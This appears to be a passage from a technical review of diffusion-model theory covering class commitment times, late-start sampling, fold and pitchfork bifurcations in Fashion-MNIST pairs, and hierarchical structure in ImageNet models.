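### How well the predicted times fit

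The predicted noise levels differ by a factor of five between the smallest and the largest Λ, and rescaling the curves by these levels brings them together. This is good evidence that samples commit at higher noise as Λ grows. The two ImageNet models give the cleanest comparison because they have the same classes at two resolutions. Doubling the image width raises the predicted σ from 1.4 to 3.3.

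The exact position is much less certain. The value 1 in the rule is a convention that Biroli and colleagues justify for large Λ, but Λ here runs only from 3 to 61. Defining the transition as the point where one well becomes two would replace Λ by 2Λ and add 0.35 to every $t_S$. This is an increase of 17% for the LSUN model and 62% for the smaller ImageNet images.

They also computed Λ from the first colour channel only, although the networks for every data set except MNIST generate three. If the channels of an image rise and fall together, the full covariance has an eigenvalue up to three times as large, which would raise the prediction for the 16-pixel images from σ ≈ 1.4 to as much as 2.9. Λ also includes variation within each class, such as overall brightness, which does not help to tell the classes apart. Excluding it would lower the prediction. Given these uncertainties, the rule predicts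 the noise level to within a factor of about two.

φ changes gradually. The two-cluster model's window lasts 2.2 units of time, which is longer than the largest $t_S$ in the table, so no pair of classes is close to the limit in which φ becomes a step.

The curves also coincide more closely than the cluster model predicts. Two tight clusters with Λ = 3.05 would reach φ = 0.55 at about $3\,t_S$, and two with Λ = 60.5 at about $1.5\,t_S$, so the curves should spread apart on the noisy side. Either the image classes differ from tight clusters in a way that offsets this spread, or the curves match only roughly.

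When φ crosses 0.775, many samples are still far from committed. Bozorgnia gives a stricter standard that follows from the exact score. If a noisy sample has a 99% chance of ending in one class, there is at least a 98% chance that this class stays the most probable one for the rest of the run. Two clones of such a sample end in the same class about 98% of the time. In the two-point model, φ reaches 0.98 only when σ has fallen to about 0.45 of its value at the speciation time.

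Memorisation does not seem to cause the common pattern, because the ImageNet models reproduce training pictures and the LSUN model does not, yet their cloning curves are similar.

The classifier also introduces error. If it mislabelled one LSUN image in twenty at random, two clones of the same class would receive the same label only 90.5% of the time. Errors can also raise φ, because a classifier biased towards one class gives unrelated images the same label more often. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models*, which repeats the cloning test on another two-class image model, warns that raw agreement can be misleadingly high for this reason or because the classes are slightly unbalanced.

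Later studies have kept the cloning test but changed what it measures. The work on discrete diffusion described above applied it to flipped spins. *Interpreting the Synchronization Gap* (2026) uses a variant on diffusion transformers, image models built from the type of network used in language models. Two runs with the same starting point influence each other up to a chosen step and then continue independently. Comparing blurred versions of the two finished images gives a commitment time for the coarse layout, and comparing what the blur removed gives a separate time for fine detail. This method needs no classifier, but it still uses an arbitrary cut-off, now the halfway point of a fitted curve.

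### Skipping the start of the run

Raya and Ambrogioni trained models with 1000 noise steps on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, celebrity faces (CelebA) at two sizes, and ImageNet. They then started the sampler at a later step, still from pure noise. A real noisy image at that step would contain a trace of signal, so pure noise is a slightly wrong input, and the error grows the later the sampler starts. Their theory predicts that image quality will hardly change if the sampler starts before the critical time, and will drop sharply if it starts after.

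The table gives FID for 50,000 generated images, where lower is better. Every run used all the steps that remained after the starting point.

| Starting step | σ | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA, 32 pixels | CelebA, 64 pixels | ImageNet, 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | about 150 | 1.16 | 3.18 | 2.15 | 3.27 | 22.7 |
| 900 | 59 | 1.21 | 3.05 | 2.06 | 3.00 | 22.9 |
| 800 | 25 | 1.32 | 3.11 | 1.91 | 3.39 | 23.9 |
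| 700 | 12 | 2.12 | 3.35 | 2.76 | 10.3 | 26.5 |
| 600 | 6.1 | 6.13 | 5.02 | 9.76 | 23.1 | 32.4 |
| 500 | 3.4 | 14.1 | 11.1 | 22.5 | 40.2 | 45.2 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 25.0 | 23.5 | 39.9 | 81.2 | 153 |

Skipping the first fifth of the run barely affects quality on any data set, and for faces at 32 pixels it even helps a little. Skipping more makes quality worse. Raya and Ambrogioni describe the change as sharp and use the point where the curve bends most as a rough estimate of the first critical time. The change looks more gradual on the scale of σ, where FID for CIFAR-10 rises from 3.1 to 23.5 while the noise falls twelvefold. Quality drops earlier for faces at 64 pixels than for faces at 32 pixels, which fits the growth of Λ with image size.

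The same kind of curve would appear for data with no classes and no transition. Take again a single elongated Gaussian cloud, which keeps one peak at every noise level, and let Λ be the variance along its longest axis. If the deterministic sampler starts at noise level σ from standard noise, the finished samples have the wrong spread along that axis, by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\sigma^2}{\Lambda+\sigma^2}}.$$

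With the LSUN value, Λ = 60.5, this factor is 0.96 at σ = 25, 0.84 at σ = 12, 0.63 at σ = 6.1 and 0.42 at σ = 3.4. As σ decreases, quality would stay almost flat and then fall in the same range as in the table, simply because pure noise stops being a good substitute for noised data.

### Gaussian late start

If the error lies mainly in the mean and the spread, one can correct it without a network. In what they call Gaussian late start, Raya and Ambrogioni add noise to the training images up to the chosen starting level, compute the mean and covariance matrix of the noised images, and draw the starting point from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. This would be exact from any starting level for the elongated cloud, and it is accurate for real images as long as the noised data are close to Gaussian.

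The aim was to improve samplers that take only a few steps. These usually start at high noise, where the early steps have little effect, which leaves few steps for the part of the run that matters. The table shows FID for the stochastic sampler of Ho and colleagues, reduced to five steps. A five-step run usually starts at step 800, and the other two columns give the best result from a search over starting points 100 steps apart.

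| Data set | Usual start (σ ≈ 25) | Best late start from pure noise | Best Gaussian late start |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 13.3 | 11.2 (σ ≈ 12) | 7.0 (σ ≈ 2.0) |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.8 | 56.4 (σ ≈ 2.0) | 42.5 (σ ≈ 2.0) |
| CelebA, 32 pixels | 40.9 | 32.7 (σ ≈ 6.1) | 14.8 (σ ≈ 0.7) |
| CelebA, 64 pixels | 48.4 | 41.9 (σ ≈ 12) | 31.2 (σ ≈ 2.0) |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | 100.0 | 95.1 (σ ≈ 12) | 75.1 (σ ≈ 3.4) |

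The score on small faces improves from 40.9 to 14.8. About a third of the gain comes from starting later and the rest from the fitted Gaussian. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because the search chose the starting point using the same score that the table reports, while the usual start stayed fixed. The gains shrink as the number of steps grows, at a rate that depends on the sampler. With 100 steps on 64-pixel faces, the stochastic sampler still improves from 15.3 to 9.3. On CIFAR-10, the deterministic sampler PNDM goes from 3.34 to 3.32.

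The best starting points are hard to reconcile with the idea of starting just before the instability. For faces at 32 pixels, the FID curve places the critical time between σ ≈ 25 and σ ≈ 6, yet the best five-step start is much later, at σ ≈ 0.7. A late start lets the sampler take smaller steps, and for small portraits this benefit evidently outweighs the error from starting with a fitted Gaussian. The best start is where the errors from step size and from the Gaussian balance, so it does not locate a transition.

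Raya and Ambrogioni present the method as a proof of concept, because a full covariance matrix becomes too large for big images. The matrix already has about 150 million entries for 64 × 64 colour images. *Warm Starts Accelerate Conditional Diffusion* (2025) avoids the matrix by using a small network to predict a mean and a standard deviation for each value from the context, which is the information the image has to match. A separate diffusion model starts from that distribution and needs far fewer steps.

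### Which faces a five-step sampler leaves out

Fast samplers can also narrow the range of what a model generates. Raya and Ambrogioni generated 50,000 faces at 64 pixels with five steps of the deterministic sampler DDIM and estimated the race, age, gender and expression of each with an automatic face-analysis library. The sampler produced too many faces that the library labelled white, and too few from the other groups, relative to the training set. Gaussian late start brought the mix closer to that of the training set and that of the full 1000-step sampler.

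Their explanation is that a few widely spaced steps cover the window around the critical time poorly, and that a later start places more steps inside it. A simpler explanation is the fitted Gaussian. On these images, the best five-step start for DDIM is at σ ≈ 3.4, where much of the variation between faces is already present in the noisy image. The covariance matrix supplies this variation directly, so the sampler no longer has to produce it. The experiment does not separate the two effects, but comparing runs from the same starting level with and without the fitted covariance could.

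The later face experiment by Aranguri and colleagues supports the observation itself, and the oversized first step in their cluster calculation is a concrete mechanism that could explain it.

### Does a flat FID curve show a transition?

Raya and Ambrogioni's theory predicts a flat stretch followed by a decline, because the noised data should be close to Gaussian before a symmetry-breaking transition. But near-Gaussian data give the same curve whether or not a transition follows. Raya and Ambrogioni also applied the Shapiro–Wilk test, which measures how far a sample departs from a normal distribution, to 500 noised images and found the data consistent with a Gaussian up to the critical point.

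Two studies found a similar shortcut without invoking a transition. *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters* (2023) replaces the first steps of the deterministic sampler with the exact solution for Gaussian data. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this formula can replace 40% of the steps with little visible change. On larger face images, replacing more than 20% causes visible distortion. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (2024) extends the test to a more efficient sampler and to photographs of animals as well as faces, and saves 15–30% of the network evaluations with slightly worse FID. These results confirm that the first steps of the run can be skipped, and explain why using only the mean and covariance of the data.

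Raya and Ambrogioni's most direct evidence of splitting is the shape of the potential between two noisy states. They took two generated images and the noisy states that led to them, and joined the two states at each noise level with a curve. Adding up the network's score along the curve gives the potential's shape. The potential has one well at high noise and two at lower noise, as in the model with two points on a line.

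But this split comes well after the noise level at which FID begins to worsen. Raya and Ambrogioni conclude that real data go through several symmetry breakings, an early one that changes the overall distribution and later ones that separate individual images. A hierarchy of classes would produce such a sequence. It is also possible that nothing splits at the bend in the FID curve, and that FID worsens there only because a start from pure noise has too little variance from that point on.

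The pair measurement does not distinguish between these readings, because it follows a curve between two particular images. A second well on that curve shows that the model separates those two images, which any model must eventually do. It does not show when cats separate from dogs. Testing whether a class splits off from a common centre requires finding the peaks of the noised density itself.

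## Pairs of Fashion-MNIST classes: whether the change is symmetry breaking

Causin and Marta studied Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. For two classes at a time, they lowered the noise and looked for the level at which the noised density gains a second peak. In both pairs they studied, the new peak appeared some distance from the old one, which stayed intact. One peak split into two symmetric ones only after they made the data symmetric by hand.

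### When a peak can appear

At a peak of the noised density the score is zero, so $D(x;\sigma) = x$, meaning that the average of the possible originals is the noisy sample itself. We can test whether such a point is a peak by moving $x$ a small distance in some direction and comparing how far the denoiser output moves. If $D$ moves less than $x$, the score points back toward the starting point. If $D$ moves further than $x$, the score points away, and the point is not a peak.

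How far $D$ moves depends on how uncertain the clean sample is. Suppose the possible originals behind $x$ have variance ξ along some principal direction of their spread. Moving $x$ by δ in that direction moves $D$ by $\delta\,\xi/\sigma^2$, and the curvature of the log-density there is

$$\frac{\xi - \sigma^2}{\sigma^4}.$$

The point is a peak as long as ξ is below σ² in every direction. Peaks can therefore appear or vanish only where the largest ξ equals σ², meaning that along one direction the variance of the clean sample given the noisy one equals the noise variance. For two data points at +1 and −1, the clean samples that could have produced $x = 0$ have variance 1, so this happens at σ = 1, the threshold that does not depend on the sampler.

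### From many dimensions to one equation

Meeting the condition does not determine what happens, because ξ may touch σ² and fall back. To find out, Causin and Marta use the Lyapunov–Schmidt reduction, a standard method for studying how the solutions of an equation appear and merge. At the critical noise level $\sigma_c$, the density is flat to second order along one direction $e$ and curves downwards in all the others. A nearby point can be written as $x = x_c + u\,e + v$, where $x_c$ is the critical point, $u$ is a number and $v$ is perpendicular to $e$. In $d$ dimensions, $D(x) = x$ then splits into one equation along $e$ and $d-1$ equations perpendicular to it.

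The reduction solves the $d-1$ equations first. Because the density curves downwards in those directions, each small $u$ and each σ near $\sigma_c$ allow exactly one nearby $v$. Inserting that $v$ into the remaining equation leaves only $u$ and σ. With $\chi = \sigma^2 - \sigma_c^2$, its leading terms are

$$0 = B\chi + E\chi u + \frac{A}{2}u^2 + \frac{F}{6}u^3.$$

Each solution $u$ is a peak or a saddle, the low pass between two peaks. The coefficients are averages over the possible originals at the critical point. Let ζ be the deviation of an original from their mean and $z$ its component along $e$. Then

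$$A = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z^3]}{\sigma_c^6}, \qquad B = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z\,\|\zeta\|^2]}{2\sigma_c^6}.$$

$A$ measures whether the originals have a longer tail on one side of $e$. $B$ measures whether the originals that are far from the mean, in any direction, lie mostly on one side of $e$.

If neither is zero, the terms $B\chi$ and $\frac{A}{2}u^2$ dominate near the critical point, and the solutions are

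$$u = \pm\sqrt{-\frac{2B\chi}{A}}.$$

The change is a fold, in which a peak and a saddle next to it exist near $x_c$ on only one side of $\sigma_c$. When $A$ and $B$ have the same sign, they appear as the noise falls below $\sigma_c$.

A pitchfork requires data that are unchanged by a reflection that reverses $e$. Every solution $u$ then has a partner at $-u$, so $A = B = 0$ and the equation becomes $u\,(E\chi + \frac{F}{6}u^2) = 0$. The solution $u = 0$ exists at every noise level, and two more branch off from it at $\sigma_c$. This requires two averages to be zero at the same point, and nothing in a collection of photographs ensures that. Causin and Marta therefore call the fold the generic case, the one to expect unless the data have a special structure.

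A similar count explains why only one direction goes flat at a time unless the data have a symmetry. A critical point with $q$ flat directions has to satisfy $d + q(q+1)/2$ equations, while $x$ and $\sigma$ together supply $d+1$ unknowns. That is enough unknowns for $q = 1$ but too few for $q = 2$. Symmetry can allow exceptions. For example, when data are spread evenly around a circle of radius $r$, both directions go flat at $\sigma = r/\sqrt2$, and the central peak opens into a ring.

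### A strut that is slightly bent

Causin and Marta illustrate the difference with two rigid rods of unit length, joined by a hinge, with a spring that keeps them straight. When a force μ pushes the ends together, the rods stay straight up to μ = 0.5 and then buckle upwards or downwards, which is a pitchfork bifurcation. If the spring instead rests at an angle of 0.1 and there is a small vertical force of 0.03, the rods bend gradually to one side as μ grows. The opposite bent position becomes possible only at μ ≈ 0.597, where it is already 0.554 radians from straight.

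Unequal classes do the same to the two data points on a line. If the point at +1 has a share $w$ of the data, the peaks satisfy

$$x = \tanh\!\left(\frac{x}{\sigma^2} + \frac12\log\frac{w}{1-w}\right).$$

When the data is split equally between +1 and −1, the central peak splits in two at σ = 1. With 51% of the data at +1, the single peak drifts towards +1 as the noise falls, and a second peak appears at $x ≈ -0.30$ when σ ≈ 0.95. With 60%, the second peak appears at $x ≈ -0.57$ when σ ≈ 0.82. The equation for the peak positions is the same as that of a magnet in an external field, where no phase transition occurs.

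The imbalance also moves the critical level. A small asymmetry $h$ shifts a pitchfork bifurcation in σ² by an amount proportional to $h^{2/3}$, so reducing the asymmetry a thousandfold reduces the shift only a hundredfold.

Going from 50% to 51% turns the pitchfork into a fold, but it changes φ, the probability that two clones agree, by less than 0.001 at any noise level. The type of bifurcation is therefore more sensitive to small changes in the data than commitment is.

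### Trousers, sneakers, pullovers and coats

Trousers and sneakers look very different, while pullovers and coats are hard to tell apart. For each pair, Causin and Marta drew 1,000 images per class, scaled the pixels to between 0 and 1, and kept the first 30 principal components, the directions in which the images vary most. The components retain 88% of the variance for trousers and sneakers and 85% for pullovers and coats, and in both cases nearly all of the difference between the class averages.

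With 2,000 known points, the score has an exact formula, so no network is needed. To find the peaks at a given noise level, the researchers repeatedly applied the denoiser to its own output with σ held fixed. Each application raises the density, so the sequence climbs to a peak. They did this from 19 starting points (the class averages, the overall average and 16 random images) at each of 60 noise levels. Once they found a second peak, they followed the saddle between the two peaks back to the noise level where it disappeared. They also resampled the images 100 times, with replacement, to see how much the coefficients varied.

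| | Trouser/Sneaker | Pullover/Coat |
|---|---|---|
| critical σ | 4.53 | 2.60 |
| $A$, in thousandths (95% interval) | 7.4 (6.5 to 8.1) | 19 (15 to 24) |
| $B$, in thousandths (95% interval) | 3.8 (3.4 to 4.1) | 22 (19 to 26) |
| alignment of $e$ with the class difference | 0.996 | 0.23 |
| weight of the second class at the two peaks | 26% and 82% | 60% and 40% |
| largest variance within each class, divided by σ² | 0.22 and 0.22 | 0.93 and 1.08 |
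| critical σ after making the data symmetric | 4.90 | 2.60 |

On the more common pixel scale from −1 to 1, the two critical levels would be σ ≈ 9.1 and 5.2.

$A$ and $B$ are clearly positive for both pairs, so both changes are folds, and the new peak appears as the noise falls. The peak's height above the saddle confirms that the changes are folds. In log-density, this height should grow as $|\chi|^{3/2}$ after a fold and as $\chi^2$ after a pitchfork, and the measured exponents were 1.501 and 1.500.

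For the control, Causin and Marta added the reflection of every point through the midpoint between the two class averages. $A$ and $B$ then vanished to within rounding error, the exponent became 2.000, and one peak split into two. When they next gave the original points slightly more weight than the reflected ones, the pitchfork turned back into a fold, and its noise level shifted with exponents of 0.666 and 0.662, close to the predicted 2/3.

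For trousers and sneakers, the asymmetry is small by this standard. Mirroring the data raises the critical σ² by 17%, from 20.5 to 24.1, the same gap as for two points on a line with shares of about 52% and 48%. The comparison is rough, since mirroring also adds shapes that no garment has, but it suggests that a pitchfork is a fair approximation for this pair at noise levels not too close to the critical one.

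Neither kind of change marks the moment when a sample commits to a class. When σ² is 5% below its critical value, the new peak for trousers and sneakers is only about half a per cent higher than the saddle, so a stochastic sampler crosses freely between the peaks. Even a sample at a peak has not committed. Just after the second peak appears, a sample at one peak has a 74% chance of ending as trousers, and a sample at the other has an 82% chance of ending as a sneaker. Few samples come near a peak, because noise with a standard deviation of 4.53 in each of 30 directions puts a typical sample about 25 units from its original.

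### A first split that does not separate the classes

The alignment in the table is the cosine of the angle between the critical direction and the line joining the class averages. For trousers and sneakers it is 0.996, so the two directions are practically the same. For pullovers and coats it is 0.23, an angle of about 77 degrees, so the density splits almost at right angles to the difference between the classes. Both peaks contain many pullovers and coats.

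The variances within each class explain why. Causin and Marta prove that two classes can produce at most one flat direction, which comes from the competition between them, if the possible originals from each class alone have a variance below σ² in every direction. Trousers and sneakers easily meet this condition, with variance-to-σ² ratios of 0.22, but the ratio for coats is 1.08. At this noise level, coats therefore vary by more than the noise in some direction, and the density splits along a difference within the class. The study does not identify that difference, but it could be between light and dark cloth.

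Pullovers and coats violate the assumption behind the eigenvalue rule of Biroli and colleagues, which is that the leading direction of variation separates the classes. For this pair, the rule would at best predict when samples split on some feature, which need not be the class label. The search also stopped at the first new peak, so it does not show when, or whether, a later peak separates pullovers from coats.

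On closed surfaces such as the sphere, topology can also force a density to have peaks that belong to no class. Marta and Causin (2026) study diffusion on such surfaces in *A Theory of Speciation in Generative Diffusion Models on Compact Riemannian Manifolds*.

### Score errors along the critical direction

At a fold, the density is flat along $e$ and steep across it. A small constant score error along $e$ can therefore shift the critical σ² a long way, while the same error in another direction meets a strong restoring force. To first order, an error with component $h$ along $e$ shifts the critical σ² by $-h/B$. The factor $1/B$ is about 264 for trousers and sneakers and about 46 for pullovers and coats.

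Causin and Marta checked this by adding a constant error to the exact score. For trousers and sneakers, an error along $e$ shifted the critical level by 264.8 times the error, compared with a predicted factor of 263.9. An error of the same size in a random perpendicular direction shifted it about 50,000 times less.

They then trained six small networks on the trousers and sneakers. Each had three hidden layers and was trained only at noise levels around the split, from σ ≈ 2.6 to 7.8. A network's output is not exactly the gradient of any density, so the researchers located the split from the points where the learned score is zero. The relative error below is the network's error at the exact critical point, divided by the typical size of the score at that noise level.

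| Width of layers, training steps | Relative error | Error along $e$ | Error across $e$ | Critical σ (exact: 4.53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 2,000 | 4.4% | 0.044 | 0.027 | no split |
| 64, 8,000 | 5.0% | 0.058 | 0.009 | no split |
| 128, 6,000 | 1.1% | 0.0012 | 0.013 | 4.57 |
| 128, 15,000 | 0.7% | 0.0036 | 0.008 | 4.67 |
| 256, 8,000 | 1.1% | 0.0070 | 0.012 | 4.79 |
| 256, 16,000 | 0.7% | 0.0022 | 0.008 | 4.48 |

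The clearest comparison is between the two networks with an error of 1.1%. Their errors across $e$ are nearly equal, but one has almost six times as much error along $e$ as the other, and its critical σ² moves eight times as far.

The two narrowest networks have errors of only 4 to 5%, yet their learned density keeps a single peak at every noise level used in training. Most of their error lies along $e$. To first order, an error of 0.078 in that direction would lower the critical σ² to zero, and these networks have 56% and 75% of that error. The formula puts the first network's split at σ ≈ 3.0, but that network showed no split there, so the formula is only a rough guide for errors this large. It puts the second network's split at σ ≈ 2.3, below the noise levels used in training, so that network might have separated the classes at lower noise.

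More training did not help the narrow networks. Going from 2,000 to 8,000 steps cut the error perpendicular to $e$ to a third but raised the error along $e$. The average error over all directions, which training reduces, is a poor predictor of whether a network will separate two classes at the right noise level.

### What is left of symmetry breaking

Ambrogioni argued in 2023 that diffusion models undergo second-order phase transitions that break a symmetry. In a second-order transition, the new states grow continuously out of the old one, as the magnetisation of iron grows from zero. At a fold, the new state instead appears at a distance from the old one, and the old one survives. *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* compares the interval in which old and new peaks coexist to a first-order transition, such as water freezing.

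The fold also weakens Raya and Ambrogioni's argument that noise matters most near the threshold. That argument relies on the central resting point becoming unstable, but when a fold creates a second peak, the old peak remains a peak. At the fold, the response to small pushes becomes infinite at the new peak but not at the old one.

Raya and Ambrogioni give a more general argument that needs no reflection symmetry. It covers any data set whose images average to zero and all have the same length, which rescaling can arrange. The centre is then a resting point at every noise level, and it must become unstable at some noise level. In the reduced equation, these two conditions make $B$ vanish at the centre but do not constrain $A$. If $A$ is not zero, a peak and a saddle first appear away from the centre, and the centre becomes unstable only later, when the saddle reaches it.

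Marta and Causin give a one-line model of this sequence, in which a point on a line moves according to

$$\dot x = -x\left[(x-a)^2 - (t - t^*)\right],$$

with $t$ increasing during generation. For $a = 0$ the centre splits symmetrically at $t^*$. For any other $a$, a new pair appears at $x = a$ at time $t^*$, and the centre loses its stability only at $t^* + a^2$. Rescaling the data guarantees an instability at the centre, but by then the new peak already exists.

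A defender of the symmetry-breaking account can reply that the term was always loose. Raya and Ambrogioni call the symmetry "implicit in the dataset" and give the example of shifted copies of similar pictures, which are about equally common in a large collection. On this reading, symmetry breaking means that a run starts with no bias toward any outcome and ends committed to one. Handke and colleagues assume even less. They ask only when a classifier can recognise the class of a noisy sample, so whether the peaks fold or split doesn't matter for their question.

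That is a reasonable defence of the word, but it loses part of the theory. Raya and Ambrogioni also define the symmetry formally, as the transformations that leave the noised density unchanged, and for 2,000 photographs of clothes there are almost certainly none except the identity. The square-root growth in the new peaks' distance from the centre and the infinite susceptibility of the old peak both follow from the exact pitchfork. Under the loose reading, these results are approximations. They are good when the classes are nearly balanced and similar in spread, and they are the first part of the theory to fail close to the critical level.

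Ambrogioni (2026), in *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models*, looks for the symmetry partly in the network. Convolutional networks treat every position in an image alike, whatever the data, which gives an exact symmetry, at least for large images. But this symmetry is between positions, not between classes such as cats and dogs. For the split itself, the analysis still assumes that the data distribution stays the same when every pixel changes sign.

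The experiments are too small to settle how often real models depart from a pitchfork. They cover two of the 45 possible pairs of Fashion-MNIST classes, in 30 dimensions, and Causin and Marta note that the full images could split at other noise levels. Their theory also finds the peaks at each σ separately, whereas a sampler lowers σ as it moves and may pass a new peak before being pulled toward it. The study ran no sampler and cloned no runs, so it measures the shape of the density but not commitment. The six networks are tiny compared with typical image generators, and they learned only the noise levels near the split. It is an open question whether a large model's errors also gather along the critical direction.

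## ImageNet models: the order in which classes and details are settled

The Fashion-MNIST study examined the shape of a noised density without running a sampler. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, measured how much of a picture survives when a trained image model noises and then denoises it. Their results suggest that some details are already fixed while the class is still open, so the sampler does not simply choose the class first and fill in the details afterwards.

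### A leopard that becomes a wolf

Sclocchi and colleagues ran the forward-backward test on a model of ImageNet pictures at 256 × 256 pixels, with 1000 noise steps. The model receives no class label, so sampling determines which of the 1,000 classes appears. After a little noise, a picture of a leopard still showed a leopard, with slightly different eyes. After more noise, the result was a different animal that kept some of the leopard's features. One result was a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, and another was a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. In another series, a car's headlights became the armrests of a sofa.

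To measure this, the researchers passed each original image and its reconstruction through ConvNeXt, an image classifier. Its early layers respond to local patterns such as edges and patches of colour, and its last layer gives one score per class, called a logit. For every layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations, which is 1 for identical activations and about 0 for unrelated ones. They used 10,000 images, ten from each class.

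The similarity of the logits dropped steeply near step 500. That step is σ ≈ 3.4 on the linear schedule of Ho and colleagues, which is usual for ImageNet models of this size, and would be σ ≈ 1 on the cosine schedule, which is common at lower resolutions. The similarity of the early layers began to fall at much lower noise and kept falling smoothly. The curves crossed around the drop in the logits, and at higher noise the early layers had the highest similarity. Three classifiers with a different architecture, ResNet, showed the same pattern.

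Since reruns and the forward-backward test agree on average, the crossing also applies to generation. At noise levels above the drop, two images generated from the same noisy sample tend to share local features but not a class. As the noise falls, the sampler fixes some local features, then the class, then the remaining local features.

Sclocchi and colleagues plotted the most common similarity among the 10,000 images rather than the average, which can make the drop look steeper. If some images keep their class and others lose it, the most common value can jump from one group to the other even when the proportion of images in each group changes gradually. A later study by the same researchers plotted the average and still found a steep drop, near step 600.

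Ho and colleagues concluded from their portraits that large noise preserves "only large scale features". Sclocchi and colleagues disagree because they found that low-level features survive. The two statements may conflict less than they seem, since "large" refers to size in the picture and "low-level" to simplicity. For example, a broad area of brown is both large and simple, and an early layer of a classifier responds to it.

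Kang, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps*, repeated the test 100 times, using each output as the next input. With steps of σ ≈ 0.34, the early ConvNeXt layers drifted from the original quickly, while the deep layers stayed close to it for much longer. At σ ≈ 2 the gap narrowed, and at σ ≈ 25 the deep layers changed slightly faster than the early ones. The study covers only 20 images. At the highest noise level, the correlations that separate the layers are below 0.1, so the survival of low-level features is a small effect, at least in this measurement.

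### A data set built like a grammar

Sclocchi and colleagues explain the crossing with the Random Hierarchy Model, which generates artificial data from a tree. The root is the class. A rule replaces it with a string of $s$ symbols, further rules replace each of those with $s$ more, and after $L$ levels the bottom row of $d = s^L$ symbols is the data. Each level has an alphabet of $v$ symbols, and each symbol has $m$ possible replacements, drawn at random once and then fixed. No two symbols share a replacement, so an uncorrupted bottom row determines the whole tree.

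The important quantity is the fraction of strings that are legal, $f \approx m/v^{s-1}$. With $v = 32$, $m = 8$ and $s = 2$, one pair in four is legal, so damage to the bottom row often produces an illegal pair, which helps reveal the error as a misspelling does.

For data on a tree, the belief propagation algorithm computes the exact probability of every symbol given a noisy bottom row. It first works up to the root, level by level, adding up the probabilities of all the strings that each possible parent could have produced. Then it works back down, combining information from the upper levels with evidence from neighbouring branches. Drawing a sample from these probabilities has the same effect as running a diffusion sampler with a perfect score.

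To find out when the class can be recovered, suppose that noise leaves each bottom symbol with probability $p$ on its true value and spreads the rest evenly over the alphabet. After averaging over the random rules, the probability on the true parent is

$$p' = \frac{p^s + f\,\dfrac{m-1}{mv-1}\,(1-p^s)}{p^s + f\,(1-p^s)}.$$

The first term in the numerator covers the case where all $s$ children are right, and the second covers the case where the string is wrong but legal and belongs to the same parent. The denominator covers all legal strings. Applying the formula $L$ times gives the probability of the true class. The table shows the results for two nearby starting values, using the numbers above.

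| Levels above the data | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| less noise | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| more noise | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The first row ends near certainty and the second ends at chance (1 in 32). The critical noise level is between them, at $p \approx 0.29$. The formula leaves this value unchanged, but any small deviation from it grows.

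Such a level exists only if $sf$ is below about 1. When one of a parent's $s$ children is wrong, the damaged string is still legal with probability $f$, and the parent then becomes wrong too. Rare errors therefore become rarer at each level up the tree if $sf < 1$, but multiply if $sf > 1$, in which case even slight noise erases the class in a deep tree.

Near the critical noise level, each step up the tree multiplies the deviation by about 1.4. Each extra level of the tree therefore narrows the range of noise over which the class is in doubt by the same factor, without moving the critical noise level. The simulated curves become steeper as $L$ grows, as this predicts. In the two-cluster model, by contrast, adding coordinates moves the window to higher noise. In the tree, the class affects the data only through the levels in between, and a longer row has more of these levels.

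The lower levels behave differently because their symbols are close to the data. A bottom symbol can sometimes survive noise that erases the class, because its remaining signal still identifies it. At low noise the order reverses, and the class stays fixed while individual symbols may change. They can change because the rules allow several spellings of the same parent. When Sclocchi and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on tree data and repeated the ImageNet measurement, its layers showed the same crossing.

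In a control experiment with two Gaussian clusters in 1,024 dimensions, class similarity also dropped, but hidden-layer similarity dropped with it and no curves crossed. A steep drop in class similarity is therefore little evidence of hierarchy, and the crossing is the more specific sign. The control is a little unfair, though, because a network trained only to separate two clusters doesn't need to represent much else, whereas an ImageNet classifier must represent colours, textures and parts.

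The tree is also very regular. Its main simplifications, according to Kang and colleagues, are that every branch has the same depth, all rules are equally likely, and no rule depends on context. They expect more realistic trees to move the thresholds but leave the overall behaviour intact. This is plausible but untested.

### Patches and words that change together

If the class changes because a symbol high up in the tree changes, many symbols at the bottom should change with it. Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, tested this idea. For each position $i$, let $k_i$ be +1 if the forward-backward test changed the symbol there and −1 if it did not. Repeating the test many times from the same original gives the correlation between changes at two positions, $C_{ij}$, which they then averaged over originals. The susceptibility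 is

$$\chi = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}}{\sum_i C_{ii}}.$$

χ is 1 if every position changes independently and 8 if positions always change together in blocks of eight. The name fits because the summed correlations between a magnet's atoms determine its susceptibility. The correlations here compare finished samples with their originals, not distant parts of one sample during a run.

The tree model predicts a peak. Close to the critical noise level, the probability $p$ needs many steps up the tree to move away from its critical value, so changes reach high levels and alter long blocks. The length of these blocks, the correlation length, grows as

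$$\xi \sim |\varepsilon - \varepsilon^*|^{-\nu},$$

where ε is the share of each symbol's probability that the noise has spread evenly and ε* its critical value. For the parameters above, ν ≈ 1.78, so halving the distance to the critical level makes the blocks about 3.4 times as long. In simulations with 512 symbols, χ peaked at ε ≈ 0.74, close to the value from the formula for $p'$. At the peak, the correlation between changes fell off roughly as one over distance across the whole row.

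Correlation in the data is not enough to produce such a peak. The researchers checked this with a Gaussian random field, a random texture in which nearby points resemble each other but which has no classes or parts. Noise erases its fine detail first and progressively coarser features later. The blocks of change therefore kept growing until the field became pure noise, where χ was highest.

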